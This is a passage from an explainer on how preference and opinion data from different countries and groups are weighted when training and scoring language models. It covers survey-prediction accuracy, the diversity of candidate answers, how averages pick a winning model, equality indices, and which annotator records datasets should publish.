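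The researchers tested this on 28,763 combinations of a country and a question, covering 131 countries. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is 0 for a perfect match. The distance was between 8.4% and 26.4% smaller than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on the writing of different communities. In a test with one model, using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance for individual groups from 0.381 to 0.267.

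Training on real opinion data can still work better than the Amazon method. Mistral 7B reached a distance of 0.217 on new questions when trained on actual survey distributions, compared with 0.292 with the Amazon method, although the latter did better with the three other models tested. The Amazon method also relies on how language models already portray each group, and the everyday-norms study found that models underestimate differences between societies. The Amazon researchers say the method's output shouldn't replace surveys.

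One of their results could mislead a developer who is choosing weights. Giving every group within a country equal weight produced slightly better estimates than weighting groups by population. With one model, the distance was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. This was at least partly because the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weights put more emphasis on the bad predictions. The population weights were also rough, since the method multiplies separate national figures. If half of a country's adults are women and 30% of adults have a degree, it assumes that 15% are women with degrees. The comparison also covered only the weights of groups within a country, so it isn't evidence about whether countries should count equally.

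A model that matches the spread of opinion in A is useful when someone asks what people there think, but less useful for giving each user a single reply. If 80% of people in A prefer blunt answers and the model is blunt 80% of the time, 68% get the kind of answer they prefer (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if the model is always blunt.

### Preferences that no candidate answer offers

All these training methods start from choices between candidate answers. Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that ordinary sets of four candidates often leave out traditional and survival values, and that making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help.

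Asking for variety produced a wider range of answers. The researchers had one model write all four answers at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

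The same change made it possible to steer models towards particular values with PRISM's prompts. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers beat the original models about half the time, as they would by chance, while those trained on varied answers won around 70–90% of the time. A single model asked for variety produced better training data than PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. This kept the annotator constant while the candidate answers changed, but the win rates may partly reflect GPT-4o's own habits.

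The candidate answers limit what any allocation of the sample can achieve. Suppose 30% of annotators want a traditional answer and pick one whenever they can, but only 15% of the sets of candidate answers contain one. These annotators will then choose a traditional answer in 4.5% of all cases. Doubling their share of the sample to 60% raises this to 9%, while keeping the original sample and including a traditional answer in 60% of sets raises it to 18%. Even if every annotator wanted a traditional answer, they could choose one in only 15% of cases with the original sets.

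Too many similar answers can also distort the result. Suppose 70% of people prefer a blunt answer to a balanced one and a balanced one to an evasive one, while 30% rank them balanced, evasive, blunt. On average, the blunt answer wins 70% of its comparisons with the other two and the balanced answer wins 65%, so the blunt one gets the higher score. If the set contains three paraphrases of the evasive answer instead of one, the blunt answer still wins 70%, but the balanced answer now wins 82.5% and comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but it requires someone to choose how to measure closeness.

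Asking for variety also has limits. After the change, 40% of Meta's sets still had no traditional answer, and a model can't produce a view it hasn't learned. Developers can let participants write their own answers, as Re3Culture did, or ask people in each country whether the candidate answers leave out common views.

### How the average picks the winner

A developer who has trained several models needs a score to choose between them, and any score that is an average has its own weights. The table gives invented accuracies for three models in the four-country world.

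| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| Average over people | **87.9%** | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Average over countries | 67.5% | **75.0%** | 72.0% |
| Worst country | 50% | 60% | **72%** |

Model X is best when every person counts equally, model Y when every country counts equally, and model Z for the worst-served country. A company could use the same test results to advertise any of the three as the best model.

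The same thing can happen with real results. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, the reward model trained on data with a 10 to 1 ratio between the groups had a total accuracy of 57%, compared with 69% for the model trained on equal groups. These totals weight the two groups equally. If the majority counts ten times as much, the unbalanced model also scores 69%, and the average no longer shows the harm to the minority.

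A score for the worst country avoids this but is sensitive to chance. If a model is right 75% of the time in each of 59 countries and the developer tests it on 100 comparisons per country, the lowest national score will typically be around 65% by chance alone. Developers should therefore publish the number of test comparisons and people for each country next to the score.

Other researchers measure how evenly a model performs across countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, August 2026) asked nine open models to predict how groups in 59 countries had answered 160 World Values Survey questions. A typical group was defined by country, age and gender. An accuracy of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual distributions were identical. The equality index is the standard deviation of the national accuracies divided by their average,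 so lower is better and 0 means that every country has the same accuracy.

GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, 0.739, but its inequality index was 0.0486, compared with 0.0286 for ChatGLM3-6B, the most equal model. ChatGLM3-6B also had the best score on a measure that combines average accuracy with equality. The models generally did better for richer countries and worse for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. In one example, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans said they trusted their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both.

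A model can improve on the equality index by getting worse in the countries it serves well. ChatGLM3-6B's combined score implies an average accuracy of about 0.68. A country two standard deviations below each model's average would then have an accuracy of about 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B and about 0.67 with GLM-4-9B. ChatGLM3-6B, the more equal model, may therefore be worse even for badly served countries. Before choosing the more equal model, a developer should look at the lowest national accuracies as well as the index.

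Jian and colleagues also tested whether preference training made models more accurate or more equal, and found no systematic gain in either. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, which came largely from US residents and weren't meant to teach national values, so the result doesn't show what training on a balanced sample would do. Giving a model a group's answers to three related survey questions worked better and required no further training. With questions chosen by keyword search, GLM-4-9B's index of inequality between countries fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255.

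Scores for smaller groups raise the same issue. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports the average, the minimum and a fairness index. On its ranking tasks, a model trained on population-averaged preferences had average scores of 0.31–0.50 and minimum scores of 0.25–0.41.

### What a dataset should publish

No developer can choose weights that suit every later use, so a dataset should let other people apply their own. The public version of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data doesn't allow this, because it doesn't show which of the 115 annotators made each of the 169,352 comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment publish records for individual annotators.

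| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| An anonymous identifier for each annotator | Weight people instead of comparisons |
| Country of residence, language and broad demographic groups | Apply population weights and check results by group |
| The target population, and the planned and actual numbers per country | See where recruitment fell short |
| The recruitment method and any design weights | Correct for unequal chances of selection |
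| Every candidate answer and how the developer produced it | Find preferences that nobody could express |
| Every individual choice, including ties | Recover views that a majority vote hides |

Identifiers are useful for interpreting an even split as well as for weighting. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that everybody is nearly indifferent or that two halves of the population have strong, opposite preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases under certain assumptions, but only if the data link each person's comparisons.

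*BA-DPO* (2026) also needs identifiers. It extends DPO by estimating how much each annotator favours an attribute that the developer wants to discount, such as length, and then removing that effect. The same technique could remove a country's preference for deferential answers if a developer treated it as a bias. Developers who make such corrections should therefore also publish the annotators' original choices.

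Design weights and population weights belong in separate columns, with the source and year of the population figures. Researchers comparing countries can then use the design weights alone, and those who want a world average can update the population figures. Having several annotators judge the same answers is also useful, because it shows how much people disagree about them. Outsiders can see this in Community Alignment, which has shared prompts, but PRISM had only one annotator per prompt, so they can't separate differences between people from differences between prompts there.

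If publishing detailed records would put participants at too much risk, a developer can let others submit their own weights, apply them to the full data, and return only the results.
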